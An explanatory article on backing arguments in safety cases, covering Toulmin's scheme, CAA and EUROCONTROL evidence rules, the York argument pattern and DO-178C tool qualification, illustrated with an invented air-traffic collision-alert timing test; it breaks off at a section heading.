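# Backing arguments: showing that safety evidence was soundly produced and properly reviewed

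## Why a test report does not vouch for itself

A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Organisations that run air traffic control centres, railways, nuclear plants or weapons systems write safety cases before they put a new system into service, and often update them afterwards. A backing argument is the part of the case that gives reasons to trust the evidence. It covers how the engineers ran a test or an analysis, what they knew, who checked their work and how carefully.

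Safety cases matter most where a regulator sets goals and leaves the means open. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) give the example of a cliff in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. A prescriptive rule would require the owner to put a one-metre rail along the edge, while a goal-based rule would require the owner to keep people from falling off but leave the method open. Anyone can check the rail with a tape measure, but the goal can't be checked that way, so the owner has to make a case for the chosen solution and an inspector has to decide whether to believe it.

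EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006), a guide from the European air traffic organisation, draws on Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. Cullen saw a safety case primarily as a company's way of assuring itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily as a way of demonstrating this to a regulator. A company with bad evidence may therefore get approval while wrongly believing that its operations are safe.

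### A small safety case

Take a piece of software that air traffic controllers rely on. It reads the radar positions of the aircraft in a controller's airspace, projects their paths a short way ahead and flashes an alert when two of them are about to come too close. A late alert is of little use, so one safety requirement sets a limit: the alert must be on the controller's screen within two seconds of the radar update that reveals the danger. The test team has put the software through its timing tests and written a report, and the result is a pass. (The example and its figures are invented. The rules that follow are real.)

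Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed. A rectangle holds a claim, which must be a statement that is either true or false. Under it come the smaller claims that together make it true, or a circle, which refers the reader to an item of evidence. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a remark on how the writer has split a claim up. Further symbols at the side give context and assumptions. In words, part of the tree for the alert software might run like this:

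- Claim 1: The collision-alert software is acceptably safe for use at this control centre.
  - Context: version 4.2 of the software, with the centre's own map and radar settings.
  - Strategy: argue separately over each kind of behaviour in the safety requirements.
  - Claim 1.1: The software raises an alert for every pair of aircraft on conflicting courses.
    - Evidence: functional test report; analysis of the source code.
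  - Claim 1.2: Every alert reaches the screen within two seconds.
    - Evidence: timing test report.
  - Further claims on accuracy, overload and so on, each with its evidence.

When a claim is split into smaller ones, EUROCONTROL expects the smaller claims to cover everything the larger claim needs, and expects the writer to have ruled out any valid counter-argument. If every split meets that standard, a reader who accepts the evidence at the ends of the branches has to accept the claim at the top. Inadequate evidence undermines the claim directly above it and, through that, every claim higher up, and the only evidence for Claim 1.2 is one document.

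### How a pass can be wrong

The report could mislead in at least six ways while every page of it reads properly.

- The wrong version. The team tested version 4.1, and a programmer then changed the alert routine before delivery. Settings matter as well as code, since the same program with another centre's map may have more work to do. Under the CAA's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019), the rulebook of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, all evidence must come from a known executable version of the software and a known range of configuration data.
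- A faulty tool. The clock in the test rig starts late, or the program that replays the radar data drops messages when it is busy and so lightens the load. The report is then a faithful copy of wrong readings.
- Unrealistic conditions. The tests used forty aircraft and a summer morning brings a hundred and twenty. The CAA's guidance calls for timing tests at minimum or no load, at normal load and at the maximum planned load, and for evidence that these loads represent actual operation.
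- An analyst's mistake. The limit applies to every alert, but the analyst compared it with the average. An average of 1.4 seconds passes comfortably even if one alert in fifty takes three.
- Omitted failures. Three runs were too slow. The tester blamed the network, ran them again and kept the good results. He may even have been right about the network, but the reader never gets the chance to ask. The CAA expects a provider to identify any contradictory evidence explicitly, and to treat the requirement as unmet if it cannot resolve the contradiction.
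- A reviewer who did not read it. The signature on the cover looks the same after a week's work as after two minutes.

Most of these leave no trace in the report. The analyst's average is a partial exception, because somebody could catch it if the raw timings are in an appendix. Otherwise, a report on a sound test and a report on a spoiled one can match word for word. The information needed to tell them apart is in the build records, the rig's calibration records, a log of every run including the abandoned ones, and the reviewer's notes. People look for a cause when a test fails, but tend to move on to the next item when it passes.

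### Toulmin's backing and the safety engineer's

The word "backing" has a different meaning in an older technical use. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published *The Uses of Argument* in 1958, partly to show that everyday arguments have more parts than premises and a conclusion. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the scheme through Toulmin's own example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject. The fact he relies on, called the data, is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The general rule that connects this fact to the claim, called the warrant, is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If a listener doubts the warrant, the speaker can point to the statutes on nationality, which are the backing. Any remaining doubt is handled by a qualifier, such as "presumably", and a rebuttal, which names exceptions (Harry's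 parents may have been aliens).

The timing report fits the same scheme:

| Toulmin's term | Harry | The collision-alert software |
|---|---|---|
| Data | He was born in Bermuda | Every alert in the tests appeared within two seconds |
| Claim | He is a British subject | Every alert in service will appear within two seconds |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Software that keeps its time limit across all planned loads in tests will generally keep it in service |
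| Backing | The nationality statutes | Knowledge of how such programs share out processor time; the record of earlier systems that passed such tests |

None of the six failures listed above is mainly a reason to doubt that warrant. Someone who suspects the clock in the test rig may fully accept the general rule but doubt the data, namely that every alert appeared within two seconds. Toulmin's scheme has no separate place for answering this doubt, but it can be applied again to the data. As Spinuzzi points out in a blog post on the book, a reader can treat a disputed datum as a claim and ask for data to support it. If the listener doubts that Harry was born in Bermuda, the speaker produces a birth certificate, and if the listener doubts the certificate, the speaker produces an affidavit from the doctor who attended the birth.

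In the safety field, backing evidence supports the data, as a birth certificate supports a statement about where someone was born, whereas Toulmin's backing supports the warrant, the rule that links data to a conclusion, as a statute supports a rule about nationality. The two are easy to confuse because safety engineers borrowed from Toulmin. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe his work as a basis of the method they use at Adelard, a British safety consultancy. They match his data to the evidence of a safety case, and his warrant and backing together to its argument. What safety engineers call backing evidence belongs with the data in this mapping.

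The boundary was less clear at first. Penny and colleagues also counted as backing any evidence from other sources that supports an engineering judgement, such as physical laws and equivalent technologies. A physical law supports a warrant, much as a statute does. The later official definitions leave out this evidence from other sources.

### Two definitions

Penny and colleagues, of the CAA and Adelard, explained SW01, the CAA's rules for software in ground-based air traffic systems, while it was still in draft. They defined direct evidence as evidence "directly related to the claim being made", and backing evidence as evidence that the direct evidence is "both credible and soundly based". In the timing example, the measured delays are direct evidence, and a calibration record for the clock is backing evidence.

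The CAA's 2019 rulebook uses almost the same wording and gives a worked example about software versions. In the example, a provider claims that its test scripts and results apply to a known version of the source code. The direct evidence is that every item has a unique number under the control of a configuration management system, which tracks versions. The backing evidence includes an audit of those numbers and evidence of the system's pedigree.

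The example also shows that whether evidence is direct or backing depends on the claim it supports. The unique numbers are direct evidence for the claim about versions, but they are backing for claim 1.2, about alerts within two seconds, because they help to show that the timing report concerns the right software. Anyone can therefore ask for backing for the backing, such as evidence that the auditor was audited. No definition stops this regress, so a regulator has to decide how far to pursue it, and the CAA decides by risk. For the least critical requirements, it accepts a competent organisation's statement that the test criteria follow systematic good practice. For more critical requirements, it expects the provider to justify and document those criteria in separate reports, and for the most critical software it also looks for a second, independent argument.

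EUROCONTROL defines direct evidence as evidence that an objective has been achieved, based on the observable properties of a product. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is trustworthy, based on the processes that produced it. It has to establish that the processes, tools, techniques and people were adequate and that the organisation deployed them properly. EUROCONTROL's manual lists what this means for each type of evidence.

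This gives process a smaller role than it used to have. Penny and colleagues wanted the industry to stop documenting "how hard people have tried" and to start giving evidence about how the system behaves. Following every procedure doesn't show that a company's alerts arrive in two seconds, but once the company has timings, the procedures are a reason to believe them. EUROCONTROL likewise considers it inappropriate, from a safety viewpoint, to certify a product against process standards such as the ISO 9000 series for quality management, but says that compliance, especially with the more specific standards, could provide excellent backing evidence.

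SW01 puts the backing, the claims about the quality of the evidence, among the claims about the system. Bishop and colleagues, two of whom had worked with the CAA on the 2001 paper, later proposed using one tree to argue that the system behaves safely and another to argue that the safety case itself is good. Separate trees let a reader of claim 1.2 see at once whether a sentence is about the alert software or the people who tested it.

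### Trustworthy is not the same as appropriate

An item of evidence can fail to support a claim even if it contains no mistakes. Its trustworthiness is how likely it is to be free of errors that matter, and its appropriateness is whether it would bear on the claim if correct. EUROCONTROL treats these separately. Backing evidence shows that direct evidence is trustworthy, while the rules for evidence in general require it to be of a type that suits the argument and to relate to the correct configuration of the system.

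Suppose the timing tests were flawless, with a calibrated clock, realistic traffic, every run on record and a reviewer who repeated the calculations. Somebody then attaches the report to claim 1.1, that the software raises an alert for every pair of aircraft on conflicting courses. The report is trustworthy, but it is the wrong evidence for this claim because it measures how quickly alerts appear, and a missed alert has no delay to measure. More backing would not help, since the figures are not in doubt.

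When the report is moved back under claim 1.2, where it belongs, it addresses exactly the right thing and would strongly support the claim if it were correct. But if the clock stopped when the software sent the alert, some time before the screen displayed it, the report is incorrect and the true delay may be over the limit.

The same mistake can make a report either inappropriate or untrustworthy as evidence, depending on what the report asserts. When a team has tested version 4.1 but the safety case is for version 4.2, a report with 4.1 on its cover may be entirely accurate. It is inappropriate evidence, and the fault lies with whoever cited it. If the cover names 4.2 instead, the report contains an error and is untrustworthy. Similarly, a report that correctly states that a test used forty aircraft is inappropriate support for a claim about the busiest hour, but one that describes the same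 test as "maximum planned load" is false.

Official lists do not always separate the trustworthiness of evidence from its appropriateness. The CAA's guidance on backing evidence from testing covers the reliability of tools and the accuracy of records, but also whether the test methods suit the behaviour in question. A reviewer will want to check both and needs to know which has failed, because the remedies differ. If the report is untrustworthy, the team has to repeat the measurements, but if it is inappropriate, they need different evidence or a more modest claim, because even accurate measurements would not address the original claim.

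## How a backing argument is built

### Process against product

A developer can argue that its software is safe by showing that it followed a prescribed process, and much certification has worked this way. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, the developer assigns each function an integrity level from 1 to 4 based on how much risk the function has to remove. A higher level calls for more rigorous methods. DO-178B, a civil aviation standard for airborne software, had a similar scale. For more critical software, the developer had to meet more objectives and ensure more independence between those who did the work and those who checked it.

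The standards rely on process because nobody can measure the failure rates that matter. According to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), a level 4 function in continuous use may fail dangerously no more than once in a hundred million hours, but testing before release can generally demonstrate one failure in ten thousand hours at best. The target for the most critical aircraft software is one failure in a billion hours, which would take 114,155 years of testing to demonstrate, by an estimate the paper cites. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of hardware parts from tests and industry records because the parts fail at random as they corrode and wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, and engineers have no comparable way to count the mistakes left in a new program.

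But a good process does not guarantee a good product. Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between the two, since a team may use all the right methods and still produce software that fails more often than it should. They cite two earlier sceptics. Redmill pointed out that the choice of methods for each integrity level rests on value judgements, and that a developer may apply the methods carefully and still fail to achieve the level. McDermid concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive.

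Much of the reasoning behind the standards is unwritten. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. They observed that the warrants, which link evidence to conclusions, are difficult to discern. A developer can therefore meet every objective without reading why meeting them should make an aircraft safe.

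Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, was blunter about process evidence in general. In *5 criteria for credibility*, a set of slides for a meeting on software certification, Jackson (2013) described claims such as "requirements were reviewed by QA" as arguments by "delegation", with "minimal credibility". He thought them acceptable for consumers but not for producers. He did not explain why on the slide, but presumably a buyer often has to take the supplier's word, whereas the supplier can examine the software itself.

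Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, add that somebody can write a process argument with little or no understanding of the design. Their own argument, which has more than 500 nodes, is about a product, the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage by its beam. They developed the argument by raising doubts about technical details and answering them from engineering documents. This exposed gaps in the public documentation but no previously unknown vulnerabilities. The exercise shows that a product argument on this scale is possible, but it can't show whether one would have improved the design, because the system had already run for nearly fifteen years.

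Habli and colleagues had by then offered a way to keep process evidence, building on earlier work by Habli and Kelly on combining process and product arguments. In their approach, the main argument should be about the product, and each process argument should support a particular item of evidence within it, covering matters such as tools, personnel and configuration management. They illustrate this with software that helps prevent a missile from launching prematurely. The main argument cites black-box tests, in which testers check the software's outputs without looking at its code. They attach to the test results an argument that the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, that the tests covered every defined safety requirement and ran on the final code and target computer, and that each test is traceable to a requirement.

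This answers the complaint that process evidence is irrelevant. The developer only has to argue from how a team ran some tests to the accuracy of the results, which is a much smaller inference than arguing from compliance with a standard to a failure rate. Critics also have something specific to examine, because it is easier to check how one team worked than whether a whole organisation complied with a whole standard.

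Some of the criticism still stands. Some delegation remains, because anyone who reads the testers' records is relying on the testers. McDermid's doubt also applies on the smaller scale, where it is unclear whether independent testers produce more accurate reports, and how much more accurate. The missile example shows the form of an argument but gives no data on this. Even a perfectly accurate report of ten thousand hours of testing can't provide the evidence that a billion hours would. Habli and colleagues accept this limit and ask the developer to show instead that confidence in the software is in proportion to the integrity it needs. This also requires judgement, but the developer now has to write it down.

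### The York pattern

Hawkins, Richardson and Kelly, in *Using Process Models in System Assurance*, give such arguments a standard shape. They work at the University of York, and their pattern is a GSN tree with blanks for the details of a project. At the top is the claim that an activity is sufficiently trustworthy. The activity is whatever work produced the evidence, such as the timing test of the collision-alert software. Five claims support it:

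- The participants are sufficiently trustworthy. They may be people, tools or organisations, and each gets a claim of its own. For the timing test they include the testers, the clock in the test rig and the program that replays the radar data.
- The inputs are sufficiently trustworthy. Here they are the copy of the software under test, the radar recordings and the test specification.
- The techniques are sufficiently trustworthy. The testers replay recorded traffic and time each alert from the radar update to its appearance on the screen.
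- The outputs are sufficiently trustworthy. These are the raw timings and the report.
- The sub-activities are sufficiently trustworthy. Preparing the recordings, running the tests and analysing the timings are activities too, and the writer applies the same five claims to each.

The York team's example shows why sub-activities matter. Engineers want to prove mathematically that a design has a certain security property. A tool called Compass translates a model of the system into contracts, which are precise statements about its components, and a tool called OCRA then checks the contracts. If the translation is wrong, OCRA may correctly check the wrong contracts. The argument therefore covers the translation as an activity with its own tool, input and output. The engineers can cite tests of both tools and a consistency check on the contracts.

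Inputs and outputs have a smaller pattern. For each review or test of a document or data file, the writer states the criterion, shows that the item met it, and explains why the check was suitable for this version of the item. The writer also claims that the checks together are enough. For the radar recordings, an engineer might compare the number of messages in each file with the radar's own log to make sure that none is missing. But a complete recording of a quiet afternoon would pass this check, so somebody also has to compare the number of aircraft in the recording with the maximum planned load.

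Every claim contains the word "sufficiently", whose meaning depends on how much confidence the safety argument needs in the evidence and on the role of each person, tool or file in producing it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a tool that generates an input file. An error in the tool matters less if somebody reviews the file by hand or if there are several inputs, so the tool needs less scrutiny. The writer records each role beside the claim. The pattern sets no general threshold for how much trust is enough. Some standards do, for instance by requiring independent testing or formal qualification of tools. Where no standard sets a threshold, the writer has to propose one and defend it.

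### Where the argument attaches

If the writer put all this directly under claim 1.2, that every alert reaches the screen within two seconds, the reader would find calibration records and staff qualifications among the claims about aircraft. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues write that when material is mixed in this way, safety cases grow large and rambling, writers include things just in case, and weaknesses are easy to overlook. They recommend two separate arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system, so a test report may appear in it as evidence or context but never as the subject of a claim. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

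Bishop and colleagues had also proposed two trees, and Hawkins and colleagues add a rule for connecting them. Every link in the safety argument is an assertion that a reader might dispute, and the writer marks it with a small black rectangle called an assurance claim point. A writer who links a claim to smaller claims is asserting that the smaller ones are enough to establish it. Linking to context means asserting that the context is right, for example that a list of hazards is the relevant one and contains no errors. Linking to evidence means asserting that the evidence is good enough for the claim above it.

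A backing argument belongs on the link between a claim and its evidence. In the alert software's case, this is the line from claim 1.2 to the timing report. The confidence argument for that link has two branches: whether the report is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate. The backing argument is the trustworthiness branch, and the York pattern is a way to fill it in. Hawkins and colleagues find that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and they keep the branches separate so that writers do not neglect appropriateness.

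In each branch, a sceptical reader needs positive grounds for belief, a list of what is still unknown, and reasons why the unknowns are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call each such unknown an assurance deficit. It may be tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the safety argument would hold even if it did. If neither is true, the developer can change the design, restrict how people use the system, find an independent source of evidence, or do more work on the existing evidence. For example, if the team can't trust its timings above a hundred aircraft, more tests might settle the matter, or the control centre could cap its traffic at a hundred.

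A full confidence argument for every link would be enormous. Hawkins and colleagues accept that in a large case the writer has to choose, starting with the links on which the most risk reduction depends. Jarzębowicz and Markiewicz (2019), in *Representing Process Characteristics to Increase Confidence in Assurance Case Arguments*, object that even then the separate argument becomes a large structure full of unrelated doubts. They would attach a small argument to the written rationale for each step of the main case, and include only what answers a particular defeater, which is a reason to doubt the step. They list eight things to document about an item of evidence:

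- its identity and version
- its authors
- the process that produced it
- the tools
- its contents
- the language and symbols in it
- the other items it depends on
- any reviews

Only details relevant to the doubt being addressed belong in a backing argument. If the doubt is whether someone can identify hazards, her long experience of software testing is irrelevant.

The two proposals put the backing in different places, but both require each piece of it to address a specific doubt. The main argument for either is convenience. From preliminary experience, Hawkins and colleagues report clearer arguments and a smaller core, but they do not measure whether reviewers find more mistakes.

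### The collision-alert report worked through

Suppose the timing report covers 60 runs, 20 each at minimum, normal and maximum planned load, with ten alerts in each run. The longest of the 600 delays is 1.8 seconds. The limit is two seconds, so the software passes by 0.2 seconds. (These details are invented, like the rest of the example.) The backing argument has to show that the report is trustworthy enough to support claim 1.2.

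EUROCONTROL lists six items as the minimum backing for evidence from testing or analysis. Each item is a claim in the argument below.

*Claim B1: The people who specified and ran the timing tests worked independently of the people who designed the alert software.* The evidence is a staff chart and the names on the design documents, test specification and run records. Independence matters in writing the tests as well as in running them. For example, a designer may believe that the delay ends when the software sends the alert, although the requirement says that the alert must be on the screen. If the testers take their definition from him, they will time the wrong interval. Minutes of a meeting at which the designer chose when the clock should stop would therefore disprove the claim, even if he had no part in running the tests. The degree of independence needed depends on the risk.

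*Claim B2: Replaying recorded traffic at three loads is an adequate way to find the longest delay.* The evidence is a written explanation of what can slow an alert down, such as the number of aircraft, the number of simultaneous conflicts and other programs on the same processor, with a list of the runs that cover each. The claim fails if the software handles conflicts one after another and the recordings contain 120 aircraft but never more than one conflict at a time. If five conflicts occurred at once, the fifth alert would have to wait for the other four. Both the explanation and the objection require some knowledge of how the software works, so the complaint of Joyce and colleagues about process arguments doesn't apply here. This claim also overlaps with appropriateness, because it is about whether the method suits its purpose.

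*Claim B3: Somebody has checked the test tools as thoroughly as the software's criticality warrants, and the testers used them properly.* The evidence is a calibration certificate for the clock, a comparison of the messages the replay program sent with those the software received, and the settings saved with each run. A change to the rig after the calibration would be a defeater. The 0.2-second margin helps decide how much checking each tool needs. A clock error of 0.01 seconds is harmless, but an error of 0.3 seconds could hide a failure. The spreadsheet used for the charts needs hardly any checking if the raw timings are in an appendix.

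*Claim B4: The testers carried out every specified test in full and followed the procedure.* The rig numbers each run automatically, so the evidence is a comparison of its log with the specification and the report. The reviewer finds 63 runs in the log but only 60 in the report. The missing three are the slow runs that the tester blamed on the network. If a network record shows a loose cable during exactly those runs, his explanation may hold. If his recollection is the only support, the slow runs count against claim 1.2 itself. In either case, the three runs have to appear in the main argument as well as in the backing, because EUROCONTROL lists the explanation of discrepancies under direct evidence.

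*Claim B5: Any earlier test evidence for bought-in or re-used products is entirely valid for this system.* Suppose the rig stopped its clock when an alert reached the display unit, and the team added the supplier's figure for how long the unit takes to draw a picture. The evidence for B5 is then a comparison of the supplier's test conditions with the centre's. The claim would fail if the supplier had used a faster processor or a simpler map. If the rig timed every alert to the screen, the team doesn't need the supplier's figure, and the writer can note that the report doesn't depend on earlier tests.

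*Claim B6: The team has identified the differences between the test rig and the control centre, and has assessed and justified their effect on the results.* The evidence is a list of the differences, with an estimate or preferably a measurement of each one's effect. For example, the rig has one screen and the centre has fourteen on a shared network. If the extra screens add at most a tenth of a second, the longest delay rises to 1.9 seconds and the software still passes. If they add three tenths, the delay rises to 2.1 seconds and the software fails, even though every figure in the report is correct.

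Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on autonomous systems for the UK's defence science laboratory, distinguish two kinds of defeater that both appear in this example. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, and a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. An out-of-date calibration certificate undercuts claim 1.2 because the reported delays may be wrong. A delay of 2.1 seconds in the control centre rebuts it. The team can respond to the undercutting defeater by recalibrating the clock and repeating the tests, but an alert that is really late needs a faster network or a change to the software.

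A comparison with the York pattern shows two gaps in the list. Nothing in it is specifically about the competence of the testers, although EUROCONTROL includes human resources in its general definition of backing evidence. Nor does it have an entry for the inputs, and the most important input is the software itself. EUROCONTROL covers that under its general rule that evidence must relate to the correct configuration. The writer should therefore add two claims:

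- *Claim B7: The testers and the analyst were competent to do this work.* The evidence is their record on similar tests. An analyst who compared the average delay with a limit that applies to every alert would defeat it.
- *Claim B8: The software in the rig was version 4.2, with the centre's own settings.* The evidence is a checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. The claim fails if the checksum in the run records differs from that of the delivered version.

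Other types of evidence need different backing. The two-second limit came from a study of hazards, and if that study was wrong, every alert could meet the limit and still come too late to prevent a collision. For deriving safety requirements, EUROCONTROL expects evidence that the process was established and appropriate, that the supporting techniques and tools had been verified and validated, and that the people were competent and experienced.

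The list for service experience, meaning the record of a product already in use, is longer. Suppose another control centre has run the alert software for three years without a late alert, and the developer wants to cite this. EUROCONTROL asks whether the product, its conditions of use and its surroundings are the same at both centres, or similar enough, and whether any of them changed during the three years. The record must be long enough to show that the software meets the requirement, and the other centre must have used every aspect of the functions in question. Competent people must have collected and analysed the data with tools that had been checked. For every reported failure, the developer must have corrected the fault or shown that it has no effect on safety. The other centre must also have had a reliable system for reporting defects, because a record without late alerts could otherwise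 mean that nobody reported them.

### Evidence about evidence

The calibration certificate in claim B3 is itself evidence, so a reader can ask for its backing. One laboratory compared the rig's clock with a reference clock, another had checked the reference clock, and auditors had visited both laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive", but a writer can end the chain in several ways.

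The simplest rule is to stop at something the audience already accepts. In their proposal for separate arguments, Hawkins and colleagues would continue until no reasonable observer could deny that the item cited is positive evidence for the claim. A certificate from a recognised laboratory is usually enough. Jarzębowicz and Markiewicz treat published standards in the same way. The writer of a safety case doesn't have to look for weaknesses in an international standard, but may have to explain why it is the right one to use. This rule depends on the observer's judgement. If everyone in an industry shares the same unjustified trust in a tool, nobody will object when the argument stops at that tool.

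The writer can also ask how much would change if the doubt were justified. Hawkins and colleagues consider an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document, and ask whether the word processor could have corrupted that document. They answer that there are no field reports of such faults, and that tests and analysis of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document anyway. The second reason is much stronger. A lack of reports means little unless people would have noticed the faults and reported them, and EUROCONTROL warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. Testing the pump makes the safety argument depend less on the document, whether or not the word processor works correctly.

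The alert team could do something similar by filming the screen and a display of the incoming radar data with a high-speed camera. If the camera and the rig's clock agree to within a few hundredths of a second over twenty alerts, the reference clock's history hardly matters, because both would have to be wrong by the same amount for an error to go unnoticed. This may well cost less than another layer of certificates. It would not detect unrealistic traffic, though, since the camera and the clock would be timing the same runs. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share such a weakness.

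Hawkins and colleagues think the effort spent on a gap in knowledge should depend on how likely the gap is to hide a false claim and how much that would damage the safety argument. The CAA's practice of asking for more documentation as requirements become more critical follows the same principle. Applying the principle still takes judgement, since somebody has to estimate the likelihood of a mistake that nobody has found.

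Many items of evidence in a safety case rely on the same arrangements, such as the system that tracks software versions. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest arguing for these arrangements once, under a separate claim at the top of the case, instead of repeating the argument beside every test report. This shortens the case but does not end the regress, because the shared claim also needs evidence. It also shows the reader how much depends on one arrangement. If the alert developer's version records are unreliable, the timing report, the functional tests and the source code analysis are all in doubt.

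### Missing evidence and generated arguments

If a writer stops at the calibration certificate, a reviewer can see that choice and question it. Something the writer forgot is harder to notice. Without claim B7, on the competence of the testers and the analyst, the argument about the timing report would still have seven claims, each with evidence, and would look complete. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez address such omissions in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*. An argument contains this fallacy if evidence crucial to a claim is missing without a valid reason.

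Their method uses a process model, a structured description of a project's tasks, roles and documents that software can read. Engineers enter the model and, separately, the requirements for each role or task. A program then compares the two and reports any requirement that has no matching evidence. The engineers either add the evidence or record why it is missing. Ul Muram and colleagues tried this on the development plan for software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. For one engineering role, the program found no evidence of a university degree or of experience with three named software products. For the development team's leader, it found no evidence of any skills.

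The program can only find omissions from a list that someone has already written. The space standard governing the project had no requirements for the skills of these roles, so the researchers took some from a railway standard and others from the needs of the industry. Without these requirements, the program would have had nothing to report about the team leader. It also checks only that an entry exists, not whether a certificate is genuine or the experience was any good. Ul Muram and colleagues describe the corrected arguments as free from the fallacy, but this is true only relative to the list. They leave other fallacies to later work, including failing to account for contrary evidence, such as the three slow runs that the alert report left out.

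Once a process model exists, a computer can also write the argument. In the York method, a file of links specifies which part of the process model goes into which blank of the pattern, and a program fills in the tree. The program can then list the claims that still lack support. Writing the argument by hand is slow and repetitive, and people make copying mistakes or treat similar evidence inconsistently. Hawkins and colleagues say that a thorough review is still essential, but that reviewers can concentrate on whether the pattern is sufficient, whether the links are valid and whether the writer has understood the role of each tool and person. After a review, the team can reuse the same pattern and links. Generating arguments this way plausibly saves time, but neither group measured how much or compared the generated arguments with ones written by people.

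The generated argument can be no better than the process model, which describes the work as somebody planned or recorded it. Ul Muram and colleagues generate arguments from plans, before anyone has done the work. For the alert software, a model might contain a task called "run all sixty timing tests", with a qualified tester, a calibrated clock and an approved specification. The program would turn this into an argument that the testing was complete. It would not check the log on the test rig, so a person would have to open the log and count the runs to find that there were 63.

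## Showing that the method was sound

A reviewer can count the runs in the test rig's log to check whether the testers did what they reported, but the count won't show her whether runs of that kind could have revealed a late alert. In the York pattern, that second point falls under the claim that the techniques are sufficiently trustworthy, and the writer has to work out what would support it.

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, first consider the type of evidence, because every type has limits that care can't remove. Testing can show that a program has errors but never that it has none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put it in 1972. Analysis depends on the accuracy of a model. Reviews are subjective, so a second reviewer may not reach the same findings. A system may have been in service for years without meeting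 the conditions that matter. Hawkins and Kelly then ask whether the particular item of evidence suits the claim and whether it is trustworthy.

For a claim about method, the writer has five things to show:

- The method can detect the problem. Engineers can check this directly by slowing the alert software down on purpose and seeing whether the rig reports late alerts.
- The writer knows how often the method misses a problem or raises a false alarm, or at least knows its limits.
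- The testers carried it out as specified.
- The tools worked.
- Other people repeating the work would get much the same result.

EUROCONTROL's minimum list for tests has no entry for error rates or for repetition.

Simple arithmetic can show some of a test's limits. The timing report covers 600 alerts, all of them on time. If one alert in 200 would be late in service, the chance of that result is 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5 per cent, so the report is fairly strong evidence against a rate of one in 200. It is weak evidence against one in 2,000, because software with that rate would still deliver all 600 alerts on time about 74 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the alerts are independent of one another and typical of real traffic, but ten alerts from the same run share the same recording and load. If only whole runs count as independent, there are 60 of them, and the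 result is fairly strong evidence only against a late alert in at least one run in every 20.

Hawkins and Kelly also suggest searching for weaknesses in a method with guidewords like those chemical engineers apply to flows in a plant. The writer lists what goes into the test and uses the guidewords to ask how each item could deviate. For example, "less", applied to people, suggests testers with too little skill. "Other than", applied to test cases, suggests a case that specifies the wrong output, so software can pass without doing what it should. Hawkins and Kelly report encouraging results from case studies but don't say how many real weaknesses the guidewords revealed.

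### How much evidence a tool needs

Civil aviation grades tools by the harm they could do, which limits the work of checking them. The rules are in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330, which covers tools.

A developer has to qualify a tool, meaning show that it can be relied on for a stated use, if the tool replaces or automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. If engineers check everything the tool produces, it needs no qualification. Otherwise the developer asks what a fault in the tool could do:

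- Under criterion 1, the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so a fault could insert an error. A program that generates code from a design model is an example.
- Under criterion 2, the tool only checks the software, but the developer also uses its result to justify skipping some other work. For instance, a tool might prove that certain calculations never overflow, and the developer might then leave out some of the tests that look for overflows.
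- Under criterion 3, the tool checks the software and could miss an error, but the developer skips nothing else because of it.

The developer combines the criterion with the software's level, which depends on how badly a failure could affect the aircraft. The result is a tool qualification level (TQL) from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
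|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the team writes down what the tool has to do in this project and tests it against that description in the setting where they will use it. The team doesn't need to know how the supplier developed the tool, so they can qualify an off-the-shelf product. From TQL-4 upwards, qualification also requires evidence about the tool's development, such as detailed requirements for the tool and tests of them. TQL-1 requires roughly the same rigour as DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software.

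The large gap between the columns makes sense because a faulty code generator can put an error into software that would otherwise have been correct, whereas a faulty checker does harm only if the software already contains an error that it misses and no other check catches. Criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 for critical software because it applies when the developer has dropped one of the other checks.

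If the alert team applied this scheme, the program that replays radar data would fall under criterion 3, since a fault in it could hide a late alert but could not cause one. It would move to criterion 2 if the team cited the timing results to justify skipping an analysis of the code's worst-case running time. Because the same program can fall under different criteria depending on how it is used, qualification applies to a tool in a particular use and doesn't transfer automatically to the next project.

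### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

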